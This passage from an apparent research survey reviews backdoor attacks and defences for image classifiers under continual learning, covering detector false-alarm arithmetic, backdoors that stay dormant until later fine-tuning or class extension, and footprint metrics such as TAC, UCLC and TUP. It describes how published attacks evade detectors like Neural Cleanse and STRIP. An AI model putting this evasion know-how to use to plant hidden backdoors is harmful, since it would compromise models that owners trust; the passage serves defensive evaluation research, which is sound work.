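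Reporting ASR next to the detection rate at each checkpoint shows whether a missed backdoor still worked.

*TMT* (2026), on detecting backdoors in robots as they act, uses similar measures. It measures the delay from the trigger's appearance to the alarm, and defines the false alarm rate as the share of trigger-free runs with at least one alarm. This definition of the false alarm rate also suits a task sequence, because an owner who gets one false alarm in ten checks still has to investigate it.

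### Ten checks at a 5% false alarm rate

If each check has a false alarm rate $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-f)^n$. The same formula gives the chance of catching a real backdoor at least once. The table assumes a detector that flags 5% of clean checkpoints and 30% of backdoored ones:

| Checks | At least one false alarm on a clean model | At least one alarm on a backdoored model |
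|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

With repeated checks, a weak detector finds nearly every backdoor, but it also flags two in five clean models. The second column of results needs to be compared with the first, because a detector that flagged 5% of checkpoints at random would flag 40% of backdoored models within ten checks.

These figures are only an illustration, because checks on successive checkpoints are correlated. Each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the last, so a natural shortcut that causes a false alarm after one task may well cause another after the next. If all ten checks always agreed, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 5%. Whatever the correlation, that chance cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the ten 5% chances.

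An owner can use a stricter threshold to limit false alarms over the whole sequence. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per check, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in no more than 5% of clean sequences. If the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with the same spread, the stricter threshold lowers its detection rate per check from 30% to about 7%. Ten independent checks would still catch 53% of backdoors, compared with 30% for a single check at the looser threshold. But if the ten checks always agreed, they would catch only 7%, and a single check at the looser threshold would be better.

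The researcher has to measure how false alarms correlate across checkpoints using clean baselines trained on the same kind of sequence. Each clean run with at least one alarm counts as one false alarm, so ten checkpoints from each of five runs count as five tests, not 50.

### When an alarm undoes an update

False alarms do more harm when the system acts on them automatically. Pawlak and colleagues save the model before each task, train it, and measure how far the parameters moved. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they restore the saved model and skip the task. The threshold comes from one clean task at the start of the sequence. This method would not suit the many attacks that poison the first task, and one clean task isn't enough to estimate how much clean tasks vary.

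In the test described earlier, 8% of tasks were poisoned and 86.2% of the detector's decisions were correct. Its false alarm rate was therefore between 6% and 15%, whatever share of the attacks it found. Over ten clean tasks, an owner would lose an average of between 0.6 and 1.5 to false alarms, even if the checks were correlated.

The method in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) scores each update and treats a large enough jump above the average of recent scores as an attack, without needing a designated clean task. It then returns the model to its state two updates earlier, so a false alarm discards the learning from two tasks. The method also depends on recent updates being mostly clean, since equally poisoned tasks would produce no jump. For a model with $p$ parameters, the full version stores $3p^2+2p$ numbers, or about 300 million for only 10,000 parameters,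 although an approximation makes the storage proportional to $p$.

Both methods address data poisoning in general. Their results do not show how often they would catch a backdoor, which may change the model much less than corrupted images of a whole class do.

### Three scans of a prompt-based model

In *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho ran established detectors at several points in a task sequence. They attacked prompt-based continual learning, in which a large pretrained image model stays fixed while the learner trains small sets of extra inputs, called prompts, and selects among them for each image. The attacker supplies the images of one class and alters 25 of them without changing any labels. For ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes of pictures, this is a poison rate of 0.1%.

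The table gives ASR for four of the six learning methods, with the target class in the first task. Each figure is an average over all tasks and over three runs:

| Learning method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

On a set of bird photographs, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100% for one method, and accuracy stayed within about one point of the unattacked models' accuracy. The early version of the trigger also fooled clean models on 34% to 97% of images. The final version fooled them on none, so its high ASR comes from the poisoned training.

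Nguyen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on an L2P model after tasks 1, 5 and 10, when it had learned 20, 100 and 200 classes. With the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse didn't flag the model in any of the three scans. The scan after task 10 was a real miss, because the attack success rate was above 99% by then. But the three scans examined successive states of one model under one attack, so they are not independent tests. Even three independent misses would be compatible with a detection rate of up to 63%. The study also didn't scan the seven checkpoints in between, so its results can't be used to determine a time to first detection.

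The attack was also a poor match for Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches, because the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The testers made this pattern three times stronger at test time than in the poisoned photographs. A mask that reproduced the strengthened pattern at its maximum on every pixel would have a norm of at least 19% of the image. Wang and colleagues found that detection on traffic signs failed for patches larger than about that size.

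The study also tested STRIP, which screens inputs to a deployed model. STRIP overlays clean images on a suspect input and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger should keep forcing the same label. At the checkpoints from task 1 to task 10, predictions varied over a similar range for triggered and clean images. This suggests that STRIP would do badly, but the two distributions could still differ within that range. True and false positive rates at each checkpoint would have measured STRIP's performance directly.

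One removal defence, feature shift tuning, did work. It resets the model's final classification layer and retrains the model on saved clean images, while pushing the new layer away from the old one. This reduced ASR to zero in the reported settings but made the L2P model much less accurate. With 1,200 saved images, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 56.9% after 10 epochs and to 53.8% after 20. With 600, it fell to 40.5% in one setting. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved accuracy but left ASR at 97% or more. Nguyen and colleagues call feature shift tuning impractical because of the lost accuracy and because it needs saved images from every task, which are not allowed in their privacy-sensitive setting. They also acknowledge that some of the defences they tested may not be the best for continual learning.

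### Backdoors that start working after an inspection

A backdoor can also be inactive when the defender inspects the model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, studied a published model that a user later extends with new classes, one of which is the backdoor's target. In the published model, the trigger lowers the scores of all existing classes equally, so the prediction stays the same. The trigger doesn't lower the score of a class added later, so that class then gets the highest score.

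In one experiment, the published model had learned nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It classified 86% of triggered images correctly, compared with 87% for a clean model. After the user added the tenth class with clean data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.95% with retraining on all the data and 100% with a replay method. With a random pattern in place of the trigger, ASR was 2% and 7%, respectively. Across three data sets and two versions of the attack, accuracy on triggered images was between 73% and 94% before the extension, and ASR was between 78% and 100% after it.

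Jiang and colleagues define ASR as the share of triggered images that the model gets wrong. But their ASR for random patterns is 7%, lower than the same model's 13% error rate on ordinary images. They therefore probably counted something narrower in the experiments, such as images assigned to the new class.

Neural Cleanse gave the published models about the same index as clean ones, or a lower one. It searches for a trigger for each existing class, so it could not search for the target class, which did not exist yet. After the extension, Neural Cleanse still missed the backdoor, and STRIP missed it in most cases, but for a different reason. When the researchers left out one part of the attack's training, the backdoor was still inactive in the published model, but STRIP could tell triggered images from clean ones after the extension, so inactivity had hidden the backdoor only from the first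 inspection.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues tested backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning activates. The attacker trains a backdoor into a pretrained image model and suppresses it before release. The victim then fine-tunes the whole model on clean data. Average ASR over five seeds was:

| Model and later task | ASR at release | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, aerial photographs (45 classes) | 0.01% | 87% |
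| CLIP, aerial photographs (45 classes) | 6% | 60% |
| ResNet18, house numbers (10 classes) | 7% | 54% |
| CLIP, tissue images (2 classes) | 13% | 73% |
| ResNet50, tissue images (2 classes) | 58% | 98% |

The ASR at release should be interpreted cautiously because the released ResNet50 classified only 2% of aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. Testing the trigger on a model that cannot yet do the task reveals little about what the trigger will do later.

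The two-class results include guesses, so the study also reports a stricter rate, which counts only images from other classes whose predicted label changes to the target when the tester adds the trigger. On tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, an older attack on ResNet50 had an ordinary ASR of 57% but a stricter rate of 2%. The study's own attack had an ordinary ASR of 92% and a stricter rate of 72%.

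Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean ResNet50 models, none of five backdoored models at release, and one of five after fine-tuning. In the one it flagged, the real target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP models, flagged all five CLIP models, and its repair reduced ASR to 2% while accuracy stayed at 95%. The study does not report running it on clean CLIP models, so this result cannot be used to estimate its false alarm rate.

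A model that passes inspection at release may therefore have an ASR of 87% one update later, or it may never become dangerous. Models prepared for house numbers had a stricter rate of 45% after fine-tuning on house numbers. When the victim fine-tuned them on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%, although accuracy was 99%. Later ASR depends on data that does not exist at inspection, so even a perfect measurement of the released model's behaviour could not predict it.

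A check made straight after a repair can also become outdated as training continues. Pruning a fine-tuned ResNet50 reduced its attack success rate from 87% to 20% and its accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy to 92%, but the attack success rate rose again to 48%.

A backdoor can also become active without new training data. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor becomes active when the owner makes the model unlearn certain training examples, for instance after a request to delete them. Defenders who inspect the model only after it learns a new task would miss this change.

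### Filtering every task as it arrives

Another approach removes the poison during training, before any checkpoint contains a backdoor. Lin and colleagues' defence applies the clustering filter described earlier to each new task. It then trains a small separate module, called an expert, for that task and freezes it. The defence also returns some suspicious images to training with corrected labels. At test time, the system sends each image to the expert whose class averages it most resembles.

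Lin and colleagues tested the defence against BadNets, the latent task backdoor and a third attack designed for continual learning, with 5% of every task poisoned. The ranges below cover the three attacks and come from single training runs, with accuracy and ASR averaged over all tasks at the end:

| Data set | Tasks | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0–99.2% | 0.3–0.5% |
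| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 93.2% | 90.9–92.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 93.5% | 91.2–92.1% | 0.2–1.2% |

An experiment with three seeds helps separate the effects of the system's parts. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the full system had an ASR of 0.08% and an accuracy of 91%. Removing the filter and label correction raised ASR to 28%, with accuracy at 90%. Removing the experts reduced accuracy to 35%, with ASR at only 0.1%. This suggests that the filter and label correction prevent the backdoor, while the experts prevent forgetting.

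The value of correcting labels is less clear. Leaving label correction out of the full system made almost no difference in that experiment. In a second experiment, which added the parts one at a time, adding label correction before the new method of choosing experts raised accuracy from 62% to 91%. Either part may therefore be enough to give high accuracy without the other.

The new defence had an advantage in the comparison with other methods because its experts trained for six epochs per task, whereas the standard setting for the other methods was one. Some of its lead in accuracy may reflect this longer training. This matters less for the attack success rate, which was still 28% when the defence used experts without the filter.

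The reported metrics also don't show the filter's own error rates. Before clustering, the filter marks every image whose label does not belong to the current task. If the attacker always uses a target class from the first task, as in one of the paper's diagnostic tests, every poisoned image in later tasks has such a label, so the filter could catch them all by label alone. Reporting the filter's true and false positive rates for each task, with a target class that belongs to that task, would show how well the clustering works.

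## Measuring the traces a backdoor leaves without relying on one detector

When a detector misses a backdoor, the cause may be the detector's search method or threshold rather than anything about the attack. Researchers who have the trigger can also measure directly how much a backdoor changes the images, the model's internal features and its parameters. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, did this for ten attacks on image classifiers. (Tajalli also led the separate *CatBack* study.)

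The study distinguishes latent stealthiness from footprints. Latent stealthiness is how hard it would be to tell a backdoored system from a clean one by any relevant inspection. Nobody can observe it, because no finite set of tests covers every possible inspection. A footprint is a difference that a particular test can measure. The study uses sixteen tests, ten for images, three for features and three for parameters.

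### Changes to the image

The simplest image metrics measure the size of the change the trigger makes. If $d_i$ is the change in pixel $i$, then

$$\|d\|_1=\sum_i|d_i|,\qquad \|d\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2},\qquad \|d\|_\infty=\max_i|d_i| .$$

A solid 4 × 4 square is a smaller change than a faint pattern over the whole image by the $\ell_1$ norm, which Neural Cleanse also uses, but a larger one by the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. A square that turns black pixels white has an $\ell_2$ norm of 4 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, compared with 1.6 and 0.05 for a pattern that changes each of 1,024 pixels by 0.05.

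The study found the same disagreement on CIFAR-10. The BadNets patch had an $\ell_1$ norm of 13, compared with 230 for Blend's overlaid pattern, but BadNets was more conspicuous by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, at 0.81 compared with 0.19. Other image metrics are designed to approximate what a person would notice, for instance by using a separate pretrained network to compare the features of the image with and without the trigger.

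The result also depends on which images the tester measures. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, uses a stronger trigger on test images than on training images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's $\ell_\infty$ norm was 0.06 in training and 0.19 at test time. A defender who filters the training data therefore has a fainter pattern to detect than one who screens inputs to the finished model.

### Separation of the internal features

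A model can represent triggered images differently from clean ones even when they look alike. The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other images in its own group, and $b_i$ its average distance to the images in the other group. Its score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)} .$$

If $a_i$ is 2 and $b_i$ is 10, the score is 0.8. An average score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and an average near 0 means they overlap. Tajalli and colleagues took features from the layer just before the classifier's output, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, and treated clean and poisoned training images as the two groups.

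The score can mislead when the poisoned images form several clusters instead of one. If an attacker gives triggered dogs, lorries and ships the label "cat", the model may place each kind in its own cluster near the cats. The study's first new metric, the Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI), compares each cluster with the clean images of the target class separately:

$$\text{CDBI}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\frac{S(B_t)+S(P_p)}{M(B_t,P_p)} .$$

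Here $B_t$ is the set of clean target-class images, $P_p$ is the set of poisoned images from class $p$, and $\mathcal P$ is the set of source classes. $S$ is the average distance of a group's images from its centre, and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. If $S$ is 1 for both groups, the ratio is 0.5 when their centres are 4 apart and 2 when they are 1 apart. A higher CDBI therefore means more overlap and a smaller footprint.

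At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, WaNet had the third-smallest footprint of nine attacks by silhouette score but only the seventh-smallest by CDBI, although the sixth to eighth places were almost tied. When poisoned images split into clusters, the distances within the poisoned group increase, which lowers the silhouette score. This probably made WaNet look stealthier here, although Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the score can penalise poisoned images for splitting.

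The third feature metric, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD), measures how far the trigger shifts the features of test images along directions that help separate the classes. A larger value means a larger footprint.

### Channels that respond to the trigger

Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, which respond to different patterns in an image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced two ways to find the channels involved in a backdoor. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel's output:

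$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k(x)-F_k(T(x))\big\|_2 .$$

$F_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for image $x$, $T(x)$ is the copy of that image with the trigger added, and $D$ is a set of test images. A defender usually can't compute TAC because it requires the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes finding a practical substitute as an open challenge.

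The second measure, an upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC), requires only the model's weights. It limits how much a channel's output can change for a given change in the image. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\text{UCLC}_k=\|w_k\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}),$$

where $w_k$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that channels with a high TAC usually had a high UCLC too.

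The study's other new metric, the TAC–UCLC Product (TUP), combines the two and adds a clean baseline:

$$\text{TUP}_k=\frac{\text{TAC}_k^{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{TAC}_k^{\text{clean}}}\times\text{UCLC}_k .$$

If the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and the channel's UCLC is 4, its TUP is 4 × 6/2 = 12. A stronger trigger that doubled both changes would leave TUP the same. Dividing by the clean model's change thus accounts for the effect the trigger has without a backdoor, as testing the trigger on a clean model does for ASR.

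Tajalli and colleagues interpret a high TUP as a sign that a channel responds to the trigger and strongly influences later layers. The claim about later layers is doubtful. UCLC describes how sensitive the channel could be, but its formula contains only the weights up to and including the channel itself, so it doesn't measure how much the channel's output affects later layers.

TUP can also miss a backdoor that occupies very few channels. DFBA, an attack that edits a finished model, uses one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10 its TAC was 413, while no other attack exceeded 15. Yet its TUP was 10.2, below BadNets' 16.2, because the study averages TUP over all the channels of the last convolutional layer. With 512 channels, a single channel with a TUP of 1,000 adds only about 2 to the average. Reporting the highest value as well as the mean would reveal such a channel.

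### Ten attacks and 76 configurations

The study used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). It trained ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small (a vision transformer) models. The main analysis covers only ResNet18, the only architecture for which all ten attacks were available. Nine attacks at two poison rates on four data sets give 72 configurations, and DFBA, which has no poison rate, adds four. The rates were usually 5% and 0.3%, with exceptions for attacks that could not work at those rates or could not use that many images.

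To combine metrics with different units, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the configurations within each data set from the smallest footprint (0) to the largest (1) and averaged the ranks. The results for each attack were:

| Attack | Trigger | Images | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Overlaid image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
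| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Overlaid image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Change of style | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in images, Adap-Patch in features, and Grond in parameters. These results largely match what the attacks' designers were trying to hide. They don't give a fair ranking of the attacks, because five of the attackers can only alter training data, four control the training process, and one edits the finished model.

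Grond comes closest to leaving a small footprint everywhere. Xu and Picek, who co-wrote the study, also helped design Grond. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the attack, attributes its small parameter footprint to spreading the backdoor over many neurons instead of concentrating it in a few.

Even a small footprint may be unusual for a clean model. Tajalli and colleagues give UCLC an ideal value of 0, but their clean CIFAR-10 model scored 6.09, while fifteen Grond models on the same data scored between 3.44 and 4.60. An auditor with enough clean models might recognise Grond by its unusually low UCLC. The difference was similar on Imagenette but absent on Tiny-ImageNet, so this check would not always work. For UCLC, distance from the clean baseline in either direction would measure the footprint better than the raw value.

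### Whether the metrics agree

If all sixteen metrics measured the same underlying stealthiness, they would put the configurations in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They computed it within each data set and then for all 76 configurations together:

| Metrics compared | Average within data sets | All configurations | 95% interval for all configurations |
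|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The intervals come from resampling whole attacks rather than single configurations, because configurations of the same attack share a trigger and are not independent. Resampling single configurations would have made the negative correlation between image and parameter metrics look statistically significant, but the interval in the table includes zero.

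The study's title implies that attacks with faint triggers tend to leave large traces inside the model. The evidence for this general tendency is only suggestive, although one pair of metrics, $\ell_1$ and TUP, were clearly negatively correlated (−0.80 to −0.47). There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that a small change to the image is a poor guide to the size of the trace inside the model.

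Some of the agreement within each place comes from metrics that duplicate each other. For example, two of the image metrics always give the same order because one is a function of the other. The average correlation was 0.50 higher within places than across them. Leaving out three derived metrics, including CDBI and TUP, reduced the gap to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. The correlation between TAC and UCLC across models was only +0.05, so the link that Zheng and colleagues found between the two measures across the channels of one model doesn't mean that they rank attacks alike.

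### A failed attack looks stealthy

If a model never learns to respond to the trigger, it has no reason to treat triggered images differently. An attack that fails can therefore leave a smaller footprint than one that works. BppAttack on Tiny-ImageNet is a clear example:

| Measurement | 5% poison rate | 0.3% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 98.4% | 4.7% |
| DSWD | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Silhouette score | 0.43 | 0.35 |
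| CDBI (higher means a smaller footprint) | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| TAC | 32.4 | 10.6 |
| UCLC (clean model: 4.19) | 7.90 | 3.95 |
| TUP | 34.3 | 3.6 |

At the lower poisoning rate, BppAttack almost stops working, as the first row shows. DSWD almost disappears, and UCLC falls below that of the clean model. Without that row, a reader might conclude from these two measures that the attack had become very stealthy.

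The silhouette score and CDBI changed much less than DSWD, possibly because they use poisoned training images, while DSWD uses triggered test images. When the attack fails, the model may still place a poisoned dog image among the other dogs, far from the clean images of the target class. The poisoned and clean images then look separate even though the model has not learned the trigger. A failed attack can therefore appear to leave separate features or not, depending on which images the metric compares.

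Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. With a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, BppAttack had an ASR of 99.8% and a DSWD of 1.91 on ResNet18, but an ASR of 3.5% and a DSWD of 0.02 on ViT-Small. The lower DSWD doesn't show that transformers hide this backdoor better, because the attack mostly failed on ViT-Small.

Low ASR does not always mean that the backdoor is absent, however. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the features of backdoored models before and after repair. They selected the channels with a high TAC and measured how similarly two models represent the same triggered images in those channels. Let $S_{\text{repaired}}$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in one layer, and $S_{\text{clean}}$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one.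 Since a model's similarity to itself is 1, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}}-S_{\text{clean}}}{1-S_{\text{clean}}} .$$

If the two similarities are 0.85 and 0.40, the coefficient is 0.75. A coefficient of 0 means the repaired model resembles a clean one, and 1 means the repair changed nothing in those channels. The coefficient stayed high for several defences that had reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

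The deliberately weakened models in *Low-ASR Backdoors* also kept a measurable bias towards the target class. A model with low ASR and a small trace may therefore never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned one that is now weak. Comparing the model with a clean baseline can help distinguish the two cases.

### Excluding attacks below an ASR floor

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings after excluding configurations with an ASR below 60%, which left 61, and then below 80%, which left 51. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in images, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in parameters. With the 60% threshold, the correlation between feature and parameter metrics fell from +0.35 to +0.29, so failed attacks may have produced a little of that agreement. The correlation between image and parameter metrics moved from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks did not cause that disagreement.

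The stricter floor of 80% leaves little evidence about two of the three winners, because Adap-Patch and Grond each kept only one of their eight configurations. The one Adap-Patch kept was CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poison rate, where its ASR was 92%. In the same configuration, Narcissus had an ASR of 99% and a smaller footprint by all three feature metrics, though only marginally by DSWD (1.90 compared with 1.91). Adap-Patch still ranked first because the study averages each attack over whichever configurations remain, and Narcissus's average included four others. Comparing attacks only on data sets and poison rates where both succeed would avoid this problem.

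The researchers also retrained the two remaining configurations 14 more times each. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached an ASR of 80%. They compared these with 28 models carrying other backdoors:

| Attack and metric | Range over 15 models | Smallest footprint among the 28 others |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch, silhouette score | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Adap-Patch, CDBI | 1.42 to 10.76 | 0.73 |
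| Grond, UCLC | 3.44 to 4.60 | 6.04 |
| Grond, TUP | 1.68 to 1.87 | 3.61 |

This is good evidence that Grond's low UCLC and TUP were not due to chance in one training run. The comparison is less fair for Adap-Patch because its poison rate was 0.3%, while the other models had 5%. In the main results, the lower rate alone reduced the silhouette score from 0.51 to 0.36 for BadNets and from 0.47 to 0.28 for Blend. Both attacks overlapped with the others on DSWD and TAC.

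Every attack above a floor also counts as equally successful. When the researchers retrained WaNet with different seeds, its ASR ranged from 64% to almost 100%. The two models with the weakest backdoors had a TUP of 5.5 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 for the rest. All of them would pass a 60% floor, yet the weaker backdoors looked stealthier.

Plotting ASR against footprint for every configuration uses more of the information. The study found almost no trade-off in images, where BppAttack and DFBA combined very small footprints with an ASR near 100%. Inside the model, less successful attacks left the smallest footprints. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet left the smallest feature footprint, with an ASR of only 42%. Among configurations with small parameter footprints, the two best trade-offs were both Grond on CIFAR-10, with ASRs of 77% and 93%.

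### Comparing footprints with ten defences

If footprints matter in practice, a defence that looks for a particular trace should do worse when that trace is small. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers, four detect suspicious samples or inputs, and three repair the model.

Initial ASR could distort this comparison. Suppose a repair leaves two attacks with an ASR of 20%, but one started at 25% and the other at 95%. The final figures are equal, although the repair did far more to the second attack. The researchers therefore predicted each footprint $m_i$ and each defence outcome $e_i$ from the data set and the ASR before the defence:

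$$m_i=\alpha_{d(i)}+\beta\,\text{ASR}_i+r_i,\qquad e_i=\alpha'_{d(i)}+\beta'\,\text{ASR}_i+u_i .$$

The terms $\alpha_{d(i)}$ and $\alpha'_{d(i)}$ are the levels for each data set. The remainders $r_i$ and $u_i$ are the parts that the data set and ASR do not explain. The study correlated $r_i$ with $u_i$.

The associations mostly matched how each defence works. Image metrics were most closely related to the outcomes of defences that reconstruct triggers, feature metrics to the outcomes of sample detectors, and parameter metrics to the outcomes of pruning and repair. No metric predicted the outcomes of all ten defences. Leaving little trace of one kind can therefore help an attack evade a defence that relies on that kind of trace, but it is weak evidence that the attack will evade other defences.

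The adjustment removes only a linear effect of ASR, and many of the attacks have an ASR close to 100%, where differences in ASR are a poor measure of how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. The two data sets also provide at most 38 configurations from ten attacks, so one unusual attack could change a correlation considerably.

### Which measurements are stable and who can make them

UCLC is the only one of the sixteen metrics that an auditor can compute from the model alone. The other fifteen require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned training images, and TUP also requires a clean model. These fifteen suit researchers evaluating a known attack, but an owner who suspects an unknown backdoor cannot use most of them.

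The parameter metrics are also designed for the channels of convolutional networks. The study did not apply them to ViT-Small because a transformer has different parts, such as attention heads, which would need comparable measures of their own.

Most of the main results come from one training run per configuration. To see how much they might vary, the researchers trained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. The table shows the typical variation, as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and how well the order of the four attacks agreed between seeds. An agreement of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no agreement:

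| Metric | Variation between seeds | Agreement on the order |
|---|---|---|
| DSWD | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| Silhouette score | 2.9% | 0.60 |
| CDBI | 6.0% | 0.27 |
| TUP | 6.9% | 1.00 |
| TAC | 16.5% | 0.67 |
| UCLC | 16.6% | −0.07 |

UCLC varied by about 17%, and its ranking of the attacks was no more consistent than chance. In the main results on CIFAR-10, UCLC was 6.59 for BadNets and 6.09 for the clean model, a difference of about 8% that could easily come from the seed. DSWD was very stable, but its values for three of the attacks were so close that small changes altered their order.

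Rerunning t-SNE on the same features also changed CDBI by 12% to 14%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CDBI's ranking of attacks agreed only moderately with the ranking computed from the original 512-dimensional features (correlations of 0.52 and 0.53). A CDBI value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same embedding.

### Repeating the measurements after each task

The researchers in the study trained each model on a single data set and measured it once. In continual learning, internal features change even when nobody has attacked the model. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained clean ResNet-18 networks on 20 image tasks and showed each checkpoint the same set of images from the first task. With replay, accuracy on that task stayed high while the features of its images drifted further with every new task, most of all in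 the later layers. A strong EWC penalty almost stopped the drift but left the networks poor at learning new tasks.

A change in a footprint between two checkpoints could come from the backdoor or from ordinary drift. As with ASR, separating them requires a clean baseline at every checkpoint. Suppose a channel's TAC falls from 12 to 9 over two tasks in the backdoored model. If it also falls from 4 to 3 in the clean model, the ratio of backdoored to clean TAC stays at 3, and the backdoor's relative effect on that channel has not changed. If the clean value rises from 4 to 6 instead, the ratio falls to 1.5.

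The tester also has to keep the same images throughout. For the silhouette score and CDBI, these include poisoned training images from the attacked task, which a researcher can save but an owner may have to delete. A separate t-SNE map for each checkpoint would make the scores hard to compare, because each map has its own arrangement and scale. Si and Qin fitted one shared map to the features from all checkpoints, but used it only for illustration and calculated their numerical results from the original features.

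Measuring only one layer is riskier in a continually trained model than in a static one. The study of footprints computes TUP only in the last convolutional layer, but the layer that changes most can depend on the learning method. In a small network with three hidden layers, Guo and colleagues found the largest parameter changes in the third layer under EWC, the first under LwF and the second under A-GEM. If TUP falls in one layer, the backdoor could be fading, or the model could now be relying on other layers to carry it. Measuring every layer would help distinguish these cases.

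Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, stores averages of the training data. These averages shift when a new task arrives, and that shift alone can change the model's features. Si and Qin replaced batch normalisation with a method that keeps no such averages. A researcher who wants to measure the model as its owner would use it cannot make that change, but can at least apply the same normalisation to the clean baseline.

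Zhu and colleagues' coefficient could be adapted to test whether a backdoor with a falling ASR has disappeared or become dormant. The checkpoint saved just after poisoning would replace the original backdoored model, a later checkpoint would replace the repaired model, and the clean baseline at the same later task would replace the clean model. Nobody has yet validated this use. A model that drifts a lot might also score low even if its backdoor still works, so the tester would need to measure ASR at every checkpoint as well.

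Testing ten attacks and a clean baseline, with five seeds and five tasks, produces 275 checkpoints for a single learning method. A smaller study could start with two or three attacks, provided it keeps the clean baseline and the repeated seeds.

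## Tests in which attacker and defender adapt, and how to report them

Most of the tests described so far ran an attack against a defence once, and neither side could respond. The results are weak evidence, whether the defence failed or succeeded. If it failed, the attacker may have tuned the attack to it, as Guo and colleagues did for SentiNet and I-BAU, and a defender who learned of the attack might change the defence and find the backdoor. Likewise, an attacker who had known about a successful defence might have done better against it.

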